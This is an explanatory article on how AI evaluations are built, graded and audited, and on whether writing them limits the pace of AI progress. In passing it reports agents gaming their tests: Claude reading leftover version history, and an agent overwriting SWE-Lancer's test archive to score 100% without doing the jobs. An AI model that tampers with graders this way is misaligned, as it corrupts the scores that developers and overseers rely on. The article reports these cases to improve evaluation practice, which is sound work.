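# Evaluation design as a constraint on AI development and deployment

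## What an evaluation is and how one is written and run

An evaluation, or eval, is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Someone writes a set of tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results by a rule. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text. Software can connect them to tools that let them run commands, edit files or browse the web, and engineers call a model used this way an agent. Developers use evaluations to choose between versions of a model, train it and decide whether to release it. A benchmark is an evaluation that many groups share and keep fixed so that they can compare models.

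Because so many decisions depend on these scores, some engineers and researchers think that writing evaluations limits how fast models improve and reach users. Others think the limit is computing power, data, or the slow process of putting models to use. Knowing what goes into an evaluation and which parts take the most work helps in judging between these views.

### The parts

Every evaluation starts from a question about the model, such as whether it can fix reported bugs without help. The tasks turn that question into specific pieces of work. The environment is what the model acts on, such as a folder of code, a database or a mock online shop. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A budget caps the model's time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A grader turns each result into a score, and a final rule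 combines the scores.

An evaluation can take little code to write in *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Meridian Labs. The author supplies a dataset of inputs and target answers, a "solver" that produces an answer to each input, and a "scorer" that grades it. For SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the program is about twenty lines long. The solver calls the model once, and the scorer uses a model to check whether the reply matches the target. An agent task needs a few more parts. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must find a secret string (the flag) hidden on a computer, the solver is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Its commands run in a sandbox isolated from the host machine. The tutorial version stops the model after 30 messages and allows three submissions, and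 the scorer only checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.

The framework comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but it can't supply a good new task, and most of the work goes into creating one.

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at one task. It produces a transcript, which records every message and tool call, and an outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

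The rule for combining results from repeated attempts can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent rollout. The chance that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds, which engineers write as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all of them succeed, pass^k, is *p*^*k*. At *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, pass@k is 98% and pass^k is 42%. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts cares about pass@k, while an airline whose customers each get one attempt cares about pass^k. Evaluators must also decide what counts as an attempt. For the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the research group Epoch AI reports the share of rollouts that pass over four full runs. A rollout that runs out of time counts as a failure, but one that ends because the model provider's servers failed is excluded.

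### Building a 50-task test

Suppose a software company wants to know whether a model can fix bugs in its code. It settles on 50 tasks, so each bug is worth two percentage points of the score. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a product have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. A shared benchmark needs more. In *Successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Wei recommends at least 1,000 examples, because scores on small sets fluctuate from one training checkpoint to the next.

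The tasks come from the company's own bug tracker, which holds old complaints and the fixes that engineers accepted. *SWE-Bench 5G* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in telecom software, also started with closed reports, 555 of them from 33 code repositories, and kept only those with clear descriptions and fixes that a machine could verify.

One complaint in the company's tracker is that the program crashes when a user exports a document with a slash in its title. The engineer who fixed the crash replaced the slash with a hyphen, and the test looks for that hyphen. The task author therefore tells the model to make the export succeed and to replace any slash in the file name with a hyphen. Without the second instruction, a model could fix the crash by using an underscore and still fail the test. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict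 on whether an attempt passes.

Then the author puts the code as it stood before the fix into a container, a sealed environment with its own operating system files and fixed library versions, so that each rollout starts from the same place. Old code often fails to run because packages it relied on have changed or vanished. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of larger coding jobs, has an agent install missing pieces until the existing tests run, then turns the successful commands into a recipe for rebuilding the environment. The container must not include the answer. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier rollouts had left behind. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* is a typical finished package: an instruction, a container recipe, a file of settings and limits, and the tests and a reference solution, which the model never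 sees.

The tests come in two groups. Some fail on the buggy code and should pass after the fix; here, one exports a document called "Q1/Q2 results" and looks for the hyphenated file. The rest already pass and must keep passing, to catch a fix that breaks something else. *SWE-Bench 5G* admits a task only if the old tests pass before the fix, the new ones fail before it, and all of them pass after it. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks, requires the grader to return 0 on the untouched environment and 1 after the reference solution has run. If either result is wrong, the fault lies in the instruction, the environment, the solution or the grader, and the procedure allows five rounds of repair. Some tests give different results on identical code. To find them, *BeyondSWE* runs each task's tests five times, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of bug-fixing tasks,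 reruns each task three times. Both discard whatever gives inconsistent results.

A task can pass all of these checks and still be bad, because they use only the known fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples from a benchmark of 500 bugs in Python projects. In one, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails at the import. In the other, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

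Having people attempt the tasks can catch some of these problems. If two engineers who have never seen the fixes work through all 50 bugs, the company learns which tasks are solvable as written, how long they take, and what score a person gets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has a "human agent" component that puts a person in the model's place. Many published evaluations skip human testing or do only part of it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific machine-learning problems, lists the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap. METR, a research group, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in human working time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* had measured human times for five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more.

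The model then reads the instruction, searches the code, makes its changes and stops when it is done or the budget is spent. Grading should happen in an environment the model has never had access to, so Datacurve extracts the model's changes as a patch and applies them in a clean container so that the model can't tamper with the grading. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could reach. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password, put in a test that always passes, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

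If the model fixes 31 of the 50 bugs, that score shouldn't be trusted until someone has read transcripts, starting with the failures. When a strong model fails a task in all of many rollouts, Anthropic suspects the task before the model. Its own Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader was marking 96.12 wrong because the answer key had 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%.

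Successful runs need to be read too. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the time. It passes tasks in which the customer requests something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because the grader checks only that the records are unchanged. A do-nothing agent is easy to run on the 50 bugs as well, and it should score zero.

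Zhu and colleagues turned cases like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Task validity holds if a model can solve the task when, and only when, it has the ability in question. Outcome validity holds if the grader reports success when, and only when, the model has solved the task. The checklist's items cover whether the environment is clean before each task, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether anyone has compared a model judge with human judges. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven failed task validity, seven failed outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, the checklist led to repairs that removed about 33 percentage points of overestimation. Most of that overestimation arose because the grader credited agents with a timed attack on a database whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the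 log, whether or not the command had run.

Repairing an evaluation can take a lot of work. When METR revised its 170 tasks, it dropped 15 and changed 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or the task was open to reward hacking, meaning that a model could get a high score in a way the author never intended. A single review isn't enough to catch every fault. A professional engineer checked every problem in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor to the SWE-bench tests, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are still broken. For that audit, investigator agents and five engineers examined each suspect task.

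After making the repairs, the company freezes the task set and gives it a version number, because changing the tasks changes the scores. When METR revised its suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one old version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The freeze has to cover everything the tasks depend on. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, sent them to live websites. Redesigns of those sites broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks and, by Zhu and colleagues' measurement, lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

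### Programs, models and people as graders

The 50-task test uses a program as its grader, which suits work with a checkable result. Programs are fast and nearly free, and they return the same result every time. But they apply their checks literally, so they fail correct work in an unexpected form and pass wrong work that happens to satisfy the checks. Datacurve, which sells training data and promotes its own benchmark as the better one, audited the graders in *SWE-Bench Pro* and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. More thorough tests catch more wrong work. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics chips, ran the code on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the arrays that held them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs graded correct by 31 percentage points.

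A model can grade things that no simple program can, such as whether a support agent showed sympathy or a research summary covered the main facts. It usually grades against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. But *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, notes that model judges are biased by the order in which they see answers and by the answers' length. In Inspect, the model under test grades its own work unless the evaluation's author names another model, so the author has to pay attention to defaults. Anthropic advises comparing the judge's verdicts closely with those of experts, using a separate judge for each quality, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information.

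Developers still check the other two against human graders. For GDPval, a test of professional work, OpenAI has experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole, an approach it calls "resource-intensive". Human grading is slow as well as expensive, and graders change their minds. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) borrows the term "criteria drift" for graders working out what they want only by looking at outputs. Husain, a consultant, saw this at the software company Honeycomb, where an expert reviewing AI-written database queries noticed inconsistencies in his own verdicts. Husain also prefers pass or fail to a five-point scale, because reviewers struggle to tell a 3 from a 4.

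Most serious evaluations combine grading by programs, models and people. In the bug-fixing test, programs could check whether the bug is gone, a model could rate the readability of the new code, and an engineer could check a couple of dozen of those ratings by hand.

### Why a score is never the model's alone

A score of "31 out of 50" describes a model inside a particular scaffold, with a particular budget. METR saw how much the scaffold can matter when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect and ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The length of task that o3 could finish half the time was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in Inspect, with 164 minutes compared to 122 in Vivaria, although the margins of error are wide enough that this may be noise. METR had no explanation for the small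 advantage that GPT-4o and o3 had in Vivaria.

SWE-bench's maintainers deal with this by keeping two leaderboards. The full one ranks whole systems, including some that make several attempts and choose among them. The other runs every model in the same bare scaffold, which provides only a command line. This makes the comparison between models fair, though a model might do better in a different scaffold.

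Budgets have the same effect. The company's model might fix 31 bugs with a cap of 30 messages and 38 with a cap of 200, and both scores would be correct. Epoch AI lists a model separately for each level of reasoning effort and shows its average cost and token count next to the score. Reports that give only a score hide these differences. Dhar and colleagues trace both this complaint and a remedy, plotting performance against budget, back to 2019.

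### What the score is for

An engineer choosing between two versions of a model cares about the difference between their scores. Tasks that both versions always pass or always fail add nothing to that difference, so the set needs tasks of medium difficulty. It also has to be inexpensive to run, because the engineer will run it after every change. A broken task that no version can pass does little harm here, because it lowers both scores equally. Anthropic keeps two kinds of set for this work. Capability evals start with a low pass rate, which leaves room for improvement. Regression evals have a pass rate near 100%, so a drop is a sign that a change may have broken something that used to work. Tasks move to the regression set once the model passes them reliably.

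Flaws in a task or its grader matter much more in training. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt a task many times and adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. The task and its grader then form a training environment, and the model learns from the grader's mistakes. If the tests accept a fix that merely hides the error message, training will make such fixes more common. The grader therefore has to stay reliable over an enormous number of attempts, some of them very strange, and the developer needs far more than 50 tasks. This is why there are automated collections such as *SWE-rebench V2*, which serves both training and evaluation. It keeps only tasks with at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The company would have to keep its own 50 bugs out of the training data, or the score would partly measure what the model had memorized.

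Whether a product is good enough depends on its users, so the test tasks should resemble what they send. The guide to vitals, an evaluation package from the tidyverse family of data tools, recommends using real support tickets with the spelling mistakes left in. Husain describes Nurture Boss, a start-up with an assistant for apartment rentals, whose staff read dozens of conversations and found that the assistant failed 66% of the time on requests such as a tour "two weeks from now". They wrote tests for such requests, and the assistant's success rate with dates rose from 33% to 95%. A product test also needs cases where the product should not act. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included both questions that call for a search and questions that don't, since a one-sided set would have favored a model that searches for everything. Deciding whether to launch also requires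 a pass mark, which isn't needed to compare versions.

A developer testing for dangerous capabilities asks whether a model could, for instance, break into a company's network, and compares the result with a capability threshold, the level at which its own policy or the law requires added safeguards or a halt. A low score is reassuring here, but it can have many causes besides inability, such as a tight message cap, a clumsy scaffold, or a grader that marks a working attack as a failure. A broken task that hardly matters when comparing two versions of a model can hide a dangerous ability in these tests. So the designer has to give the model the best scaffold available and a generous budget, and look hardest for faults that lower the score. Faults that raise it, like the SLEEP rule in CVE-Bench, can trigger unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI uses evaluation results in its Preparedness Framework,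 its policy for handling severe risks, and warns in its audit of *SWE-Bench Pro* that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a model is safe enough to release.

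## The view that evaluations set the pace of AI progress

Several well-known AI researchers think the hard part of improving AI is now deciding what to measure and building a good test of it, though they don't all mean the same thing by this. If they are right, AI can advance only about as fast as people can write evaluations.

### Four versions of the claim

Yao's *The Second Half* (2025) gives the broadest version of this view. Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, researchers competed to invent training methods and treated tests as an afterthought. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations when Yao wrote, while the report of the workshop that supplied its main benchmark had about 1,300. Methods were hard to invent, but researchers could create a test simply by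 scoring machines on something people already do, such as translation or chess.

Yao thinks this period ended with a general recipe, in which developers train a large model on huge amounts of text, let it reason before it acts, and then apply reinforcement learning. A new method for one task might raise a score by 5%, but the next general model might raise it by 30% even though it wasn't designed for that task. Harder benchmarks don't help for long, because the same recipe soon solves them. Yao writes that from here on, "evaluation becomes more important than training."

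Yao wants more realistic tests, not simply more of them. By 2025 AI had beaten world champions at chess and outscored most people on the bar exam, yet it had barely affected economic output. Yao suspects that unrealistic tests are the cause. Most tests have an AI agent work alone from a single instruction, whereas customer service requires an ongoing conversation with the customer. Most also treat every task as independent. An engineer gets better at fixing bugs in a codebase as she learns her way around it, but a benchmark of 500 separate bugs doesn't measure that kind of learning. Yao hopes that tests without these assumptions would force researchers to invent new methods. The essay gives no evidence that test design, rather than slow adoption by businesses, explains the missing economic effect.

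Wei, a colleague of Yao's at the time, sees evaluations as incentives and calls them "the objective function for AI researchers", the quantity that researchers try to maximize. In Wei's view, a key job of a team's leader is to choose which evaluation to pursue. Wei also gives an example of a shortage of good evaluations. Models got good at summarization and translation faster than researchers could write good tests for those tasks, so researchers stopped measuring them. The example also counts against the view that evaluations set the pace of progress, since the models improved without good tests to guide them.

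Lambert (2026), who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means raising a score through repeated small improvements. Lambert grants that this is expensive, but says that developers know how to do it and know much less about how to create a meaningful benchmark for the best models.

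The narrowest claim is about products built on models. In *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Ng (2024), an AI entrepreneur and teacher, calls evaluations a barrier to faster progress, particularly for custom applications that write free text. For example, a team with one agent that does research and another that writes up the results might want to know whether adding a fact-checking agent would help. The team can't hire experts to reread the output after every change, and Ng found that scores from a model acting as judge were sometimes too noisy to show whether a change had helped. A run of 1,000 examples can also take tens of minutes to hours, while a team might want to try 20 ideas in a day.

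To improve a model, developers need a signal that distinguishes a better version from a worse one. For reinforcement learning, a machine must be able to compute that signal. AI is also speeding up the rest of the work. If these claims are all true, producing the signal becomes the slow step.

### Telling better from worse

Developers use evaluation scores to guide their decisions. In RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for a course on training models, Lambert tells students that every training decision in the course, from the data mix to which version to release, rests on benchmark scores.

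Early in the development of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, the team built a system to test whether Copilot's suggestions worked. It copied large numbers of code repositories, set up the environment for each one, and ran the repository's existing tests. Husain, who saw this firsthand, calls it a massive engineering undertaking. The system let the team run thousands of experiments and measure each improvement. Husain's field guide therefore advises companies to plan AI work by counting experiments rather than features.

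Developers can also get a signal from user feedback and manual testing, without written evaluations. Anthropic developed its coding agent, Claude Code, by making quick changes and listening to employees and outside users. It added evaluations later, first for narrow matters such as concision and then for harder ones such as over-engineering. The makers of Bolt, an AI app builder, already had a widely used agent when they started on evaluations, and they built their evaluation system in three months. In Anthropic's experience, teams get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition. But once a product has many users, people complain that it has gotten worse and the team has no way to check.

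The premise is almost certainly true if a colleague's complaint counts as a signal. If only written evaluations count, it holds for mature products and large training efforts, but not for every stage of development.

A good signal isn't always enough, either. Husain's guide quotes Eugene Yan, an applied scientist at Amazon, on a project to moderate online content. Nothing worked for the first two or three months. Then a new technique came along, and Yan's team solved the problem within a month. The team could already tell that its earlier attempts were failing, but it had lacked a method that worked.

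### A score that a machine can compute

Reinforcement learning involves too many attempts for a person to grade each one, so it suits some tasks better than others, depending on how hard the results are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Someone can invent a new diet in a minute, but testing it takes years.

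In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Verification is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and a machine can run many checks at once. The result should also closely track the quality of the solution and rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them. Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all of these properties. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by guessing and checking.

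Evaluation writers matter here because they can make a task easier to verify. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, a machine can check any number of solutions. Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to create a training environment.

Verifier's law has less evidence behind it than the word "law" implies. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that benchmarks struggle to become popular unless they have nearly all of the properties that make a task easy to verify. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and models may have improved at hard-to-verify tasks too. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can dismiss any failure by saying that the task was impossible.

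Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses a similar idea in *Verifiability* to explain why models are much better at some tasks than others. Older software automated what programmers could specify step by step, while AI automates what people can verify. He thinks this is why models have improved quickly in math and code but lagged in creative and strategic work. Where no automatic check exists, models have to learn a skill by imitating people or by generalizing from other training.

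The pattern is less neat within AI research. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without help at 79% of the tasks they are given in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That code should be fairly easy to check, since a machine can test whether it works and time how fast it runs, so something other than difficulty of checking must explain the low success rate.

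Reinforcement learning is also only part of training. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from later stages of training. SemiAnalysis attributes much of this to more computing power for reinforcement learning, which fits the rival view that compute sets the pace. Google, Anthropic and xAI gained a lot from scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to write a grader.

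### The demand for training environments

Making tasks and graders for reinforcement learning has become an industry. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for Epoch AI's newsletter. They concluded that creating tasks and environments had become "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities", because without good ones, developers risk wasting much of their training compute.

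The tasks have to be difficult, but not too difficult. If a model fails or passes every attempt, there is no better attempt for training to steer it toward. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one, so new tasks are needed as models improve.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website for agents to practice on costs around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Mechanize, a company that makes environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so a bad task can waste more in compute than it cost to make.

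One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks kept the company from earning more. In a real bottleneck, suppliers would see customers wanting more than they can make, as these founders describe, but suppliers also have reason to say that demand is strong.

Outside coding, much of the work is writing down what "good" means. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI to do their old jobs, describes how a writer called Katya found work with the data company Mercor. On one project, hundreds of people wrote questions for a chatbot, drafted an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. A program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for advertising copy or a financial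 analysis, and AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to create one.

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, with about 91% coming from foundation model developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) takes these figures from a report by The Information and adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In July the company bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). It now plans to open an office in Asia and seek Chinese developers as customers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

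Mercor's revenue covers many kinds of data and evaluation work, and the few figures for environments alone differ. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected AI labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even the larger figure is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on research computing in 2026.

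These sums can't show which input limits progress, because even a cheap input can limit it if developers can't buy enough of it at the right quality. The shortage seems to be of good tasks rather than of tasks in general. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, describes developers who now work out what each purchase adds to a model and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

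Public tests still cover little of what people do for a living. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 job tasks, or about 5%. The benchmarks reached 29 of the 36 computing and math occupations, but only 12 of the 89 in the main healthcare group. Mercor has an interest in finding gaps. It also counted only public benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered, so developers' private tests could fill some of the gaps.

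### A ten-week cycle

Evaluation could matter more as AI speeds up other work. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer takes ten weeks to produce an improved model, two of them for evaluation and eight for everything else. Making evaluation instant would save two weeks, a fifth of the time. If AI made everything else four times faster, the eight weeks would shrink to two, and evaluation would take up half of a four-week cycle. Making evaluation instant would then double the developer's pace. If evaluation still took two weeks, no speedup elsewhere could get the cycle below two weeks.

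Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law, and it applies to any step that doesn't speed up. Suppose four of the eight weeks are a training run whose length depends on how many chips the developer has. If AI shortens only the other four weeks, to one, the cycle takes seven weeks, with four for training, two for evaluation and one for the rest. Training then slows the cycle more than evaluation does. In the original example, if AI speeds up evaluation fourfold along with everything else, evaluation still takes a fifth of the cycle. The arithmetic also assumes the steps happen one after another. A team that writes its tests while the model trains may lose no time to writing them.

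Some of the other work is speeding up. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, EconoTimes reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. In *Still So Early*, Berjikly counted an average of 15 days between major releases from the three leading labs in 2026, down from 51 days in 2023. That is one writer's count, and part of the change could come from labs releasing more versions of each model.

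Faster coding can make a step other than evaluation the slowest. At Anthropic, the number of code changes that engineers merged each day grew more than tenfold, and source control, the system that stores and combines everyone's changes, became the biggest bottleneck in development. The company replaced the system with one of its own in five months.

Ng has since pointed to another slow step. In *ChatGPT Grovels, Qwen3 Takes on DeepSeek-R1, Johnson & Johnson Reveals AI Strategy*, Ng (2025) writes that when building a prototype takes much less time, "the bottleneck shifts to getting feedback from users". Ng's solution is to ask strangers in public places to try the product. Developers learn from user feedback what is better and what is worse, so Ng's observation supports the idea that signals are scarce. It also shows that the scarce signal may have to come from people using the product, which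 no one can write in advance.

### Adopting a new model within days

The argument is more practical for companies that build products on other developers' models. Anthropic says that when a stronger model comes out, teams without evals face weeks of testing, while teams with them can upgrade in days. If major releases do arrive every 15 days, a team that needs three weeks to test a model will still be testing it when the next one comes out.

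Goyal (2025), in *Five Hard-Earned Lessons About Evals*, sets a stricter standard, that a team's evals should let it put a new model into its product within 24 hours. Goyal says the software company Notion did this for several releases in a row. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, say that a test system at the video-editing company Descript, based on real users' projects, produces results on quality, cost and speed less than six hours after a change of model. But according to the announcement for Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), a training session for product builders, most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product.

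Much of this evidence comes from people with something to sell. Goyal runs Braintrust, which sells evaluation tools. Husain sells consulting and a course on evals, and Anthropic benefits when customers move quickly to its newest models. They have seen many teams up close and may well be right, but their evidence is a set of success stories, with no comparison between similar teams with and without evals. A company that can test a model in a day may also have better engineers or a product that is easier to change, and either could help explain its speed.

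Goyal's most detailed example comes from Braintrust. The company wanted a feature that would automatically improve customers' prompts, and it had a test for the feature long before any model could do the job. GPT-4o scored 10%, too low to be useful. Later, GPT-4.1 scored 46%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 51% and Claude Sonnet 4 58%. Braintrust shipped a first version two weeks after Claude Sonnet 4 came out. Goyal doesn't say how many examples the test had, so the last seven-point gain could partly be noise. The test probably saved Braintrust some weeks at the end, but the company spent most of the wait without a good enough model.

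One member of Goyal's audience, who worked on government services, had seen little difference from one upgrade to the next and doubted that new models often change everything. Goyal agreed that the effect depends on the task. Since GPT-3.5, models have been able to name the movie a quote comes from, so a team whose product does only that gains little by switching to a new model within a day.

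## The view that compute, data and use set the pace

People who doubt that evaluations set the pace of AI progress still accept that developers need some way to tell a better model from a worse one. They think a rough way is usually good enough, and that developers run short of other things first. A step can be necessary without being the binding constraint, which is the step that would bring the final result sooner if it were done faster.

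No single author makes the whole case for this view. It draws on evidence that models improved faster while benchmarks became less useful, on estimates of how much computing power research needs, on signs that skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to others, and on the experience of teams that improve their products by watching people use them.

### Faster progress on worn-out benchmarks

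A benchmark saturates when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. If developers needed good tests to make progress, saturation should slow them down. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). Three months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

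The most detailed evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. They reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), though Anthropic did supply free tokens.

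METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

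The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

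Data on unreleased models strengthened the case. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the newer internal models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

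METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

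Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If a shortage of good evaluations were about to stop Anthropic, its researchers would probably have mentioned it in 15 interviews. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see how closely METR looked at evaluation.

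Even if the pace did double, evaluation could still take up much of a developer's time. In the ten-week example, evaluation takes a fifth of the cycle, so the developer could become nearly five times as fast without speeding up evaluation. A doubling would be impossible only if evaluation had taken more than half of the old cycle and hadn't sped up at all. METR's finding therefore counts against the strongest claim, that AI advances only as fast as people write evaluations, unless Anthropic has also been getting new evaluations twice as fast. It may have been, since developers keep many of their tests private and can add new ones as public benchmarks stop being useful.

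The finding also comes from benchmarks, so it measures the speed of progress only where tests exist. Epoch AI's own study found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and math, where a machine can check the answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, though it had too little early data to be sure. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR gives a similar warning about its time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can finish with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's test tasks as "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no algorithm can score.

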